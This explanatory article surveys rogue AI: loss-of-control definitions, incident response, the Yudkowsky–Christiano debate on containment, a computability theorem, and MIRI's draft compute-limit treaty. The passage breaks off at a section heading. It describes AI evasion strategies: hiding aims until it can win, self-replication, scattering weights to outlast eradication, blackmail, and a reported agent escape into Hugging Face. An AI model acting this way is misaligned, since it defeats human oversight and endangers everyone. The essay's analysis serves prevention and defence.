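# Preventing rogue AI systems or detecting and stopping them after they emerge

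## What rogue AI is and what prevention and response mean

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own course outside the control of any person or organisation. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry decades before anyone could build a dangerous AI system. Prevention means stopping such a system from being built or from escaping. Detection and response means finding a rogue AI after it emerges, stopping it and repairing the damage. Almost everyone wants both, but people disagree about whether response can work at all against a capable system, and so about how much to rely on prevention.

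### Models, weights and copies

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is called a weight. Developers run the network on billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake, rather than writing the weights by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with guidance from more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main phase of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These chips and the data centres that house them are usually called compute.

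After training, the developer has a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the hardware that training took.

A model on its own only turns an input into an output. To act in the world, it needs additional software, which developers call scaffolding. This software gives the model a goal, passes its output to tools such as a web browser, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the process. The model, scaffolding and tools together make up an AI system, and a system that works towards a goal over many steps is an agent. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

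Copying a model's weights to another machine with enough chips, and adding some scaffolding, produces a second system as capable as the first. The two run independently, so an engineer who switches off one leaves the other running. By contrast, if an agent moves only its scaffolding to a new machine and keeps calling the model through the developer's paid service, the developer can end the escape by closing an account. Much of the debate is therefore about who holds the weights, and about autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and there is no central way to shut down every copy of those models.

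### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is a wider term than rogue AI. Bengio and colleagues use it for cases in which nobody controls what one or more general-purpose AI systems do, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This includes a rogue AI that nobody can readily stop. It might also include many automated systems that interact too fast for people to intervene, even if none of them resists anyone. It does not include a chatbot that threatens its users, because its operator can turn it off.

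Other organisations use different definitions. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a paper from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly define loss of control as the point at which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. They also describe a US Senate bill of September 2025 with a much broader definition, which includes AI systems that behave contrary to human instruction or operate beyond their intended scope. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and found the same range, from definitions that cover failures already happening to ones that apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent systems.

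The definition of rogue AI can decide in advance whether response seems to work. Counting every disobedient agent makes response look easy, because people recover from loss of control all the time, while counting only unrecoverable cases makes response fail by definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* usefully leaves the question open by including both cases where recovery requires major sacrifices and cases where it is impossible.

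Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a scheme for handling such events on whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible. Defenders need a response plan for the first case, but only measures taken beforehand can help in the second. He adds that some scenarios could move from the second category to the first, for example if autonomous robots needed cryptographic authorisation built into their hardware, or if people could always shut down a power plant by physical means. Whether defenders could stop a given AI therefore depends partly on the AI and partly on what they have prepared and how soon they notice.

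According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would need three things to escape control: the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the access to do so. The tendency may come from misalignment, a conflict between the system's goals and what its developers or users intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, because it had learned to pursue the wrong goal competently.

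A system can be misaligned without being out of control, however. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that sufficient safeguards might keep it under control. Prevention can therefore work at several points. Developers can try to give the system the right goals, keep it and its weights behind strong security, withhold access to anything critical, or decline to build it.

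### Rogue AI and misuse

Misuse is a different problem from rogue AI, although the damage may look the same. When a criminal uses an AI system to rob companies, a person chooses the targets and takes the profit. Police can look for that person, and arresting them may end the robberies. No person directs a rogue AI, so there is nobody to arrest, deter or bargain with.

A person deliberately releasing an AI is the border case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as one way loss of control could happen. The motive may be malice, but Bengio and colleagues mention that some people may also want less human control over AI, or grow attached to an AI system and want to free it. After such a release, the person has no more power over the system than anyone else, and responders face much the same task as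 if it had escaped by itself. Prevention is very different, because better training and containment help a careful developer avoid an accident but don't stop someone who wants to release the system.

### From prevention to recovery

Computer security teams have long divided their work between prevention and response. The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), assumes that another incident is inevitable. It advises organisations to protect their systems and also to be ready to detect an attack, respond to it and recover.

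At a bank, for example, prevention and preparation include limiting who can log in to which system, installing software fixes and keeping backups. One night an employee's account begins copying customer records to an unfamiliar address. Detection happens when monitoring software raises an alert and an analyst concludes that an intruder is at work. The security team then contains the intrusion by suspending the account and disconnecting the affected machines, so that the intruder can get no further, though hidden programs may survive on the disks. To eradicate the threat, staff delete those programs, fix the weakness that let the intruder in and search the rest of the network for other footholds. For recovery, they restore the systems from clean backups, check them and resume normal service.

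Containment and eradication are easily confused, but the difference matters a good deal for AI. Containment buys time to work out a proper remedy, as NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* of 2012 explains, and it can be useful without being complete. Eradication means removing the intruder entirely. Responders who underestimate how far an intruder has got may unknowingly leave the attack running elsewhere, as Nelson and colleagues warn, and against a very sophisticated intruder they may have to replace the hardware of every compromised machine. The 2012 guide also has a category for incidents beyond recovery, such as when a thief has publicly posted sensitive data. A bank cannot unpublish its customers' records even after cleaning its computers, and a developer whose weights are on the open internet has the same problem.

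For a rogue AI, containment means stopping it from spreading or acting freely, even if copies of it survive. One measure, borrowed from the study of epidemics, is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. When R is below 1, the population shrinks. Defenders can lower R by removing copies faster or by resource denial, which means cutting the system off from compute, network access, money and human help. Eradication is more demanding because it requires removing every copy, working or dormant. In a scenario Gruetzemacher describes, eradication fails because the system splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When governments appear to be relaxing their emergency measures, the program reassembles the weights and restarts the system. He concludes that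 lifting containment before the threat has gone returns everyone to the starting point.

The bank analogy is weakest on authority. The bank owns its machines and may unplug any of them, but copies of a rogue AI could sit on computers with thousands of owners in dozens of countries, and no single security team has the right to switch them all off. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) write that ordinary tools such as firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not suffice, and that containment may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

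Much depends on the response window, the time between the first detectable sign of a rogue AI and the point after which nobody can stop it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies to make such signs easier to track. They list seven signs, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and rate the situation on a scale from 0 to 5, where level 1 means the signs appear only in research settings and level 5 means corrective measures no longer work. However, the scale gives no durations, and a system that conceals its actions may pass through the middle levels before anybody records them.

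### Why the answer matters

If a single escape would be fatal, defenders have to prevent every one. They have to watch everyone who could build a dangerous system for as long as building one remains possible. The number of such people may well grow. Bengio and colleagues note that cheaper training methods and ways to spread training across many sites increasingly allow groups with modest resources to develop powerful systems.

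Prevention gets harder as more developers become capable of building an uncontrollable system. Suppose, for illustration, that each such developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of letting a system escape, independently of the others. With ten developers, the chance of a decade without an escape is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent. With 1,000 developers, it drops to about one in 22,000. To restore the 90 per cent through prevention alone, each developer would have to become a hundred times less likely to let a system escape. If defenders stop 99 of every 100 escapes, the chance of a decade without an escape that defenders fail to stop is also about 90 per cent, even if developers change nothing.

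The calculation overstates how much response helps, because it assumes that each escape has an independent chance of being stopped. If some systems are too capable for any defence, response will always fail against them, however well it works against others, and only prevention can protect against them. Much of the disagreement about rogue AI is about whether such systems are likely and how soon they might arrive.

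Response also requires intrusive monitoring. Nelson and colleagues recommend that a single organisation continuously monitor its networks, hardware, staff activity and outside suppliers. Watching for rogue AI would require something similar at data centres and cloud companies, though looking for signs of a system already running is a narrower task than tracking everyone who might build one. Gruetzemacher makes a related case for resilience, the ability of infrastructure and institutions to withstand and recover from an attack or a drastic response to one. He considers resilience politically easier than pausing AI development. He also concedes that the harshest containment measures, such as shutting down power supplies, could harm billions of people. A society that relies on response therefore needs enough resilience to survive such measures.

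### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can't release a rogue AI to see whether anyone catches it, so the available evidence is indirect. Uuk and colleagues argue more generally that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions, so weak evidence may reflect a limit on safe experiments and says little about whether the ability exists.

Theoretical arguments start from what a capable system would have reason to do. They are almost the only guide to systems far more capable than today's, but they are only as good as their assumptions about those systems. Epidemics and computer worms have left long records of real outbreaks and countermeasures, but pathogens and worms do not plan.

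Laboratory tests examine actual models, usually one ability at a time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 such studies and judged the experimental case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They found only two studies on autonomous replication, with conflicting results. All the systems in their review date from mid-2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That year's incidents now provide evidence from outside the laboratory.

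The rest of the work is about the defenders. Engineers have assessed what it would take to cut off compute or shut down networks, and governments and research groups have written response plans and run tabletop exercises. This work tests whether people would notice in time, agree on what they were seeing and have the authority to act. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there was no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

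## The argument that a capable rogue AI cannot be contained once it exists

The case for relying on prevention is strongest if nobody could contain a capable AI after it went rogue. The argument that nobody could has five premises:

1. The system hides its aims until it can win.
2. It copies itself widely, onto machines its opponents cannot reach.
3. It finds attacks that defenders have not imagined.
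4. It acts faster than people can decide what to do.
5. Defenders who fail the first time get no second try.

If all five hold, the response window has closed by the time anyone sees a reason to respond.

The argument took shape over about a decade. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI might hide its intentions, and called the moment it stops hiding them the "treacherous turn". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the full argument in a 2022 MIRI essay, *AGI Ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2022 Cold Takes blog post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky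 reached a similar conclusion from the more modest assumption that AI systems are no cleverer than people but very numerous.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), responds to Yudkowsky with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. The agreements matter as much as the disagreements because they show how much of Yudkowsky's argument an informed critic accepts.

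### Hiding until it can win

Bostrom argues that a weak system with unwelcome aims does better to cooperate, because its developers will retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaves. A well-meaning system cooperates too, so developers can infer little about a system's aims from even a long record of cooperation. The two behave differently only once the badly motivated system is strong enough to resist its developers. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky adds that such a system could hide how clever it is.

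Christiano doubts that last part, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and training selects against those that hold back. Before anyone has an AI that can design molecular machines, they will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. This is a good reply to the worry that an AI could hide its abilities, but it doesn't address whether an AI could hide its aims. Christiano agrees that above some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training, because good behaviour preserves their influence over the world.

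A better objection to the treacherous turn is that the first rogue systems may attack while they are still weaker than humanity, because waiting could lower their chances. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord on a model that knows its developers will replace it within months. In Ord's view, it might have to rebel as soon as it had any chance of success. Suppose such a model would have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year, but only a 5 per cent chance of still running by then. Waiting would give it a 4.5 per cent chance of winning, so it would do better to attack today with a 10 per cent chance, even though it would probably fail and alert people to the danger. The forum analysis also suggests that an early system might attack too soon because it is overconfident or misunderstands its situation.

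A model has less reason to act early if it expects its successor to share its aims, or has already hidden a copy of its weights somewhere safe. It would then lose little by being replaced, so it could wait. Early, rash attempts are plausible, but they can't be counted on.

Karnofsky expects some warnings but doubts they would change much. In his Cold Takes scenario, people occasionally catch AI systems stealing or lying, but the world keeps using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, where there are warning signs but people go from not fighting to fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to win together.

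### Copies and the hardware they need

In his argument, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The developer could then use the training compute to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply further.

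These figures assume that such an AI arrives around 2036, and they depend heavily on the cost of running it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord said that developers were increasingly improving results by letting models compute for longer on each task. This makes each use more expensive, by a factor of 10,000 in his example. At that cost, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would fall to about 30,000. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, concluded that the world might not have enough compute for the first superhuman AI to stage a rebellion, and that researchers could study it in the meantime. Ord agreed, but said that it would not stay expensive forever. If costs fell tenfold each year, the factor of 10,000 would be gone in four years.

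Having many copies doesn't protect rogue AI systems from being switched off. Karnofsky accepts that if their intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. In his scenario, the systems therefore need a headquarters, meaning property where they can operate safely. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people to rent it for them, or take over a company's server farm while faking signs that they are doing the company's work. With enough weapons and human allies, they could eventually deter an attack on their headquarters, as many small countries deter attacks today.

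Spreading makes it harder for a rogue AI to hide, because renting servers takes money and copying weights creates network traffic, and either may attract attention. The forum analysis illustrates this with an invented logistics AI called LogiCore-7, which passes its safety tests and then stores spare copies of itself under the guise of fault tolerance. A separate security agency spots unusual encrypted traffic, another monitor flags the extra compute, and human operators cut the system off. Because this outcome is invented, it is not evidence that such monitoring would work. But the scenario does illustrate a real conflict for a rogue AI, which is easy to switch off if it never spreads but leaves traces for defenders to find if it does.

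### Attacks that nobody has imagined

Yudkowsky compares people facing a superior AI to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. He thinks a much cleverer system would exploit similar gaps in our knowledge, especially about the human mind. The 2025 book similarly argues that nobody can predict how a superhuman AI would win, only that it would.

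In Yudkowsky's usual example, which he gives in the MIRI essay, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms microscopic machinery that builds better machinery. The result spreads through the atmosphere, enters people's bloodstreams and kills everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superior intelligence could do.

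The example is meant to answer the most natural objection, which is that any AI needs chips and electricity, and people control both. A system that can build its own infrastructure no longer depends on ours. Until it can, defenders can stop it without foreseeing its attack by cutting off something that every attack needs. Safeguards built on physical limits rely on this. The dispute is about how much a system could achieve while it still depends on hardware that people can reach. Even in Yudkowsky's story, a company has to make the proteins and a person has to mix them. Better screening of DNA orders might catch the attempt at that stage, unless the sequences were too unfamiliar for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

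Christiano objects that an AI with these powers would not appear suddenly in a world otherwise like today's. Less capable systems would come first, and by the time it appeared, they would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research. In the second case, defenders would also have far better technology than today's, which Yudkowsky's scenario in effect leaves out.

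### Speed and the missing second try

Yudkowsky supports his claim about speed with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. The comparison is limited because Go has exact rules and a computer can play millions of games quickly, whereas a new weapon or factory usually needs physical tests, which take time however fast the designer thinks. Hacking and persuasion need far fewer physical tests.

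Christiano accepts that events could move quickly. He expects AI systems to get better at improving themselves gradually, with no sharp threshold, but he thinks AI would probably take only years, and possibly only months, to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition. He also sees a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a later assessment of the exchange, argued that gradual progress could still end in a jump to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, which would upset any plan to build up defences first with moderately capable AI.

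According to Yudkowsky, most of the danger comes from the lack of a second try. People usually solve hard technical problems by failing, learning and trying again, but they can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. Christiano agrees that people must succeed on the first attempt that really matters, but he thinks experiments and smaller failures can teach them a lot beforehand. For containment, that would mean practising on weaker rogue systems. Yudkowsky expects this to help less than it seems, since an AI won't seriously consider overthrowing its creators until it thinks it can. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, study whatever problems it was concealing.

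Even if defenders stop one rogue AI, they must be ready for the next. Yudkowsky estimates that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too.

### Whether well-behaved AIs could stop a rogue one

If people are too slow, defenders could use AI systems too. Christiano argues that trustworthy AIs could advance safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly and use up the "free energy" that a rogue AI might otherwise exploit, which might include spare servers, easy profits and unfixed security holes. Karnofsky's own post partly supports this idea. He warns that if people kept human-level AI scarce, a single escaped system could make money and acquire servers with little competition.

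This reply now influences what AI companies do. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He wrote that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against rogue agents in real time, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

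The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that good AIs would fail to stop a bad one in many scenarios. One of his four reasons is that attack may be easier than defence, because a defender has to protect every weak point while an attacker needs only one. The forum analysis turns this into a "single domain theorem", which holds that if an attacker can win in any one field that is enough for a takeover, such as biological weapons, strong defences in other fields don't help. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, and it doesn't establish whether such a field exists. The analysis rates biology as strongly favouring attackers, but describes its ratings as speculative.

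Byrnes's next reason is that people would not trust the good AIs enough. The treacherous turn makes this worse, because a government choosing an AI to guard its networks can't easily tell a loyal system from one that is waiting to turn against it. A cautious government would make the AI ask permission before every important step, but then the AI could act no faster than the officials who answer.

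A defensive AI would face legal limits even if its owners trusted it completely. According to the forum analysis, a private security company's AI might have little right to act outside its clients' servers. A police AI would have to wait for a crime on its own territory, and an army's AI acting abroad could start a war. A rogue AI can use any server it breaks into. Defenders have some advantages, including lawful access to money, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities. Governments could also write looser rules for defensive AI in advance, but according to the analysis, such rules could themselves be dangerous.

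Another of Byrnes's reasons is limited resources. Someone has to pay for the compute used to guard the world's networks, and that compute isn't earning money for its owner. The last reason is that defence may require stopping bad AGIs from being created. The good AIs would then be doing prevention, because they would have to interfere with other people's projects before anything had gone wrong.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees three options left:

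- People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI.
- They could entrust the defence to a friendly AI that is not corrigible, which means that it does not accept human correction or shutdown.
- They could build a massive defence against all AGIs in the aftermath of an AGI catastrophe.

He considers all of these unlikely. It is hard to build an AI that is both safe and powerful enough, responsible people would be reluctant to use one aggressively, and mistakes could be disastrous.

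Building defences after a catastrophe is possible only if enough people survive, in which case defenders would get a second try after all. An AI guardian that ignores human orders can act at full speed only because nobody can stop it, so if its makers got its aims wrong, they would have created the kind of system they wanted protection from.

Byrnes makes a strong case about what would probably happen without preparation, but a weaker one about what is possible. Trust, legal authority and budgets depend partly on choices, and governments can make some of those choices before an emergency.

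The defending AIs might also change sides. Yudkowsky expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and not with humanity, partly because they could check each other's promises by examining each other's code. Karnofsky likewise thinks a balance of power between companies or countries would not help if AI systems everywhere have goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate.

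Christiano replies that early AI systems will probably be too messy to analyse one another in this way, so they will have to judge each other by behaviour, as people do. He also thinks developers can train an AI to find convincing objections to other systems' proposals without relying on its loyalty. Plotting is also risky for an AI, because an investigator could pose as another AI. These points apply more strongly to early systems than to the superintelligences Yudkowsky has in mind.

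Perfect obedience wouldn't remove the problem either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many people control AGIs that can improve themselves, and one of those people orders an attack first. This is strictly misuse rather than rogue AI, but it means that the "good" AIs a defence depends on may belong to owners who are fighting one another.

### What the computability theorem proves

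*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that fundamental limits of computing make total containment impossible. The Max Planck Society brought the claim to a wide audience with a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The paper's proof is short and sound, but it shows much less than either title suggests.

It builds on Alan Turing's result of 1936 about the halting problem. Some programs finish and some run forever, and Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, which will happen. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues then reason by contradiction:

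1. Suppose there were a procedure, Harm, that could always tell whether a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T finishes. It is therefore harmful if T halts, and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would reveal whether T halts. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

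Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program on any input. Their unusual definition of containment requires a control strategy to block a program when it would harm people and allow it otherwise. A guard who blocks every program prevents harm but fails this definition, because he also blocks harmless programs. Containing a rogue AI in the ordinary sense doesn't require such perfect judgement, since an engineer can cut the power to a machine without knowing what it would have done next.

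The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply within weeks, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER argued that although no procedure can check every program, engineers can establish that a particular one is safe, especially if they designed it to be easy to check. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that because nobody can verify the alignment of an arbitrary model, designers should build guarantees into a model's architecture, including one that it always halts.

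Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be as small as one likes but never zero. Their 2016 draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, also acknowledges that people run billions of programs every day without proof of safety and that nothing terrible has happened, but they were not sure the same would hold for a superintelligence.

A newer theorem is more useful for comparing prevention with response. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who enforces a ban on a particular action. Watching a program run will eventually reveal any violation, because a violation happens at a definite moment. But no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can clear every safe program in advance. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of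 two primes, and perform the banned action only if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is true. A time limit makes every program checkable in principle, but in the worst case the checker has to run the program for essentially the whole limit.

If anything, this limit constrains prevention more than response, because it rules out perfect inspection beforehand but still allows violations to be detected by watching the system. This helps defenders only if they can survive the first violation. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs also suggest that the hard cases seldom arise in ordinary software and come mostly from deliberate attempts to defeat the checker, which a rogue AI might make.

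CSER's reassurance does not fully cover neural networks. Engineers can check programs they wrote to be checkable, but training produces a network's weights, and nobody can yet reliably read a system's intentions from them. This is a practical difficulty, not a mathematical impossibility, and Yudkowsky draws the same distinction. In the MIRI essay, he says that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but he is pessimistic about what they will manage in time.

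### How much argument alone can settle

Both sides agree about the extreme case. Christiano writes that if incredibly powerful unaligned AI systems were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future. The argument for prevention therefore succeeds if the gap in ability between AI and humans is large enough, and it doesn't depend on the AI using microscopic machines.

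Nobody can work out by reasoning how large the gap will be when the first serious rogue AI appears. It depends on how much the system costs to run, how soon someone notices it, and whether the defenders have AI of similar ability that they are willing to use. These factors could also change from year to year.

The five premises are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities could understate the chance that all of them are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, multiplying would give about 33 per cent. But a vastly superior system would probably hide, spread, surprise people and outpace them, while a clumsy one might manage none of these, so the chance that all five hold could be much closer to 80 per cent. The conclusion also may not need every premise. An AI that made no attempt to hide could still win if it moved fast enough, so refuting a single premise doesn't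 show that containment would work.

Christiano's broader complaint is that Yudkowsky is much more confident than his arguments justify. Christiano says that if Yudkowsky's intuitions were as reliable as he believes, he should be able to predict events better than other people. Christiano notes that he mostly states his own disagreements without argument, so they are open to a similar complaint. Someone can accept that a superintelligence would be unstoppable and still think it is worth preparing for the weaker systems that may come first.

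## What preventing every dangerous system would require

If nobody could contain a superintelligence, people would have to prevent anyone from building one. The most detailed recent plan for this is a draft international agreement that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. The draft illustrates how much full prevention demands, and it too depends heavily on detection and response.

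### The arithmetic of never failing

Suppose 20 developers are able to build an uncontrollable system, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. Over ten years, or 200 developer-years, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or about 87 per cent.

The figure drops to 18 per cent if there are only two developers, or if all 20 continue but each becomes ten times safer. To lower it to 1 per cent with 20 developers, each would need a yearly failure rate of about one in 20,000.

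This calculation assumes that developers fail independently and at a constant rate. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Developers use similar methods and may share blind spots. In the extreme case where all 20 always fail together, the ten-year risk is only about 10 per cent, the same as for a single developer, but any failure would produce 20 uncontrollable systems at once.

The rate probably also rises as AI gets more capable. Economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an 18-month sprint from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this illustrative model, three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months, so a safe first year would give little reassurance about the rest.

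Nobody knows the real failure rate, but the calculation implies that prevention can succeed over a long period only if there are very few developers or each one has an extremely low failure rate.

### What the agreement would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Member states would promise not to build it or let anyone on their territory build it. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the agreement limits the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training, which is easier to measure.

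| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |
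| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

The main limit on training compute is well below what developers already use. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using these models, many of which are freely available, but nobody could train them much further.

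The rule on chips makes the rule on training enforceable. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the lower limit easily but would struggle to break the upper one.

Better algorithms would slowly undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, 16 chips could train a model in nine days that would once have taken them two years. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading training across many sites. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

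### Inspections and penalties

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, with a technical body to do the daily work. Other countries would join later. Members would have to find all clusters above the limit and bring them under monitoring.

Large clusters are easy to find. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For these, investigators would need sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. The draft gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but its timetable allows two years for those with 16 to 100 chips.

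New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines used to produce them.

Inside a monitored facility, inspectors would use cameras and measure power consumption. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

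A state that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve every such inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries also gather their own intelligence.

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions, but these decisions also need consensus, so enforcement between the two great powers ultimately depends on the threat of force. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, even in a country that never signed. That member would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was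 gone, and the others would agree in advance not to retaliate.

### Prevention has a response window too

Prevention still requires someone to notice a forbidden training run and stop it before it finishes. But the run takes place in a building full of chips, with power lines and staff, which is much easier to find than a program hidden on unknown machines.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) explains that once a dangerous model has been trained, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, because a finished model needs only a few chips to run. They could not rely on deleting it, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and nobody has a reliable way to prove that all of them are gone. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI agreement, concludes that not training such a model at all would be far less burdensome.

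The time available to stop a run depends on its size and the number of chips. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in about 28 hours, and 100,000 would pass it in under three. Inspectors probably wouldn't arrive in time in either case. But the limit is deliberately low, and a run 100 times larger would keep 10,000 chips busy for nearly four months. Inspectors could have hours or months, depending on how far above the limit runs become dangerous, which nobody knows.

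Destroying the world's AI chips and shutting down their production would give defenders much more time, because anyone breaking the ban would first have to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues say that might take a decade or more. They chose to allow the chips because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI.

That choice makes a pause harder to sustain over time, as Gan's model of two rival countries illustrates. One country starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with its paused rival. If both keep acquiring compute, after two years it would need less than six months. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterring cheating requires more intensive monitoring, and by month 19 the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months. The exact dates mean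 little because they depend on assumed payoffs, but any pause that lets compute grow would face this problem. MIRI's draft would slow that growth by restricting research on better chips and letting the council cap production.

### The case for prevention and the objections to it

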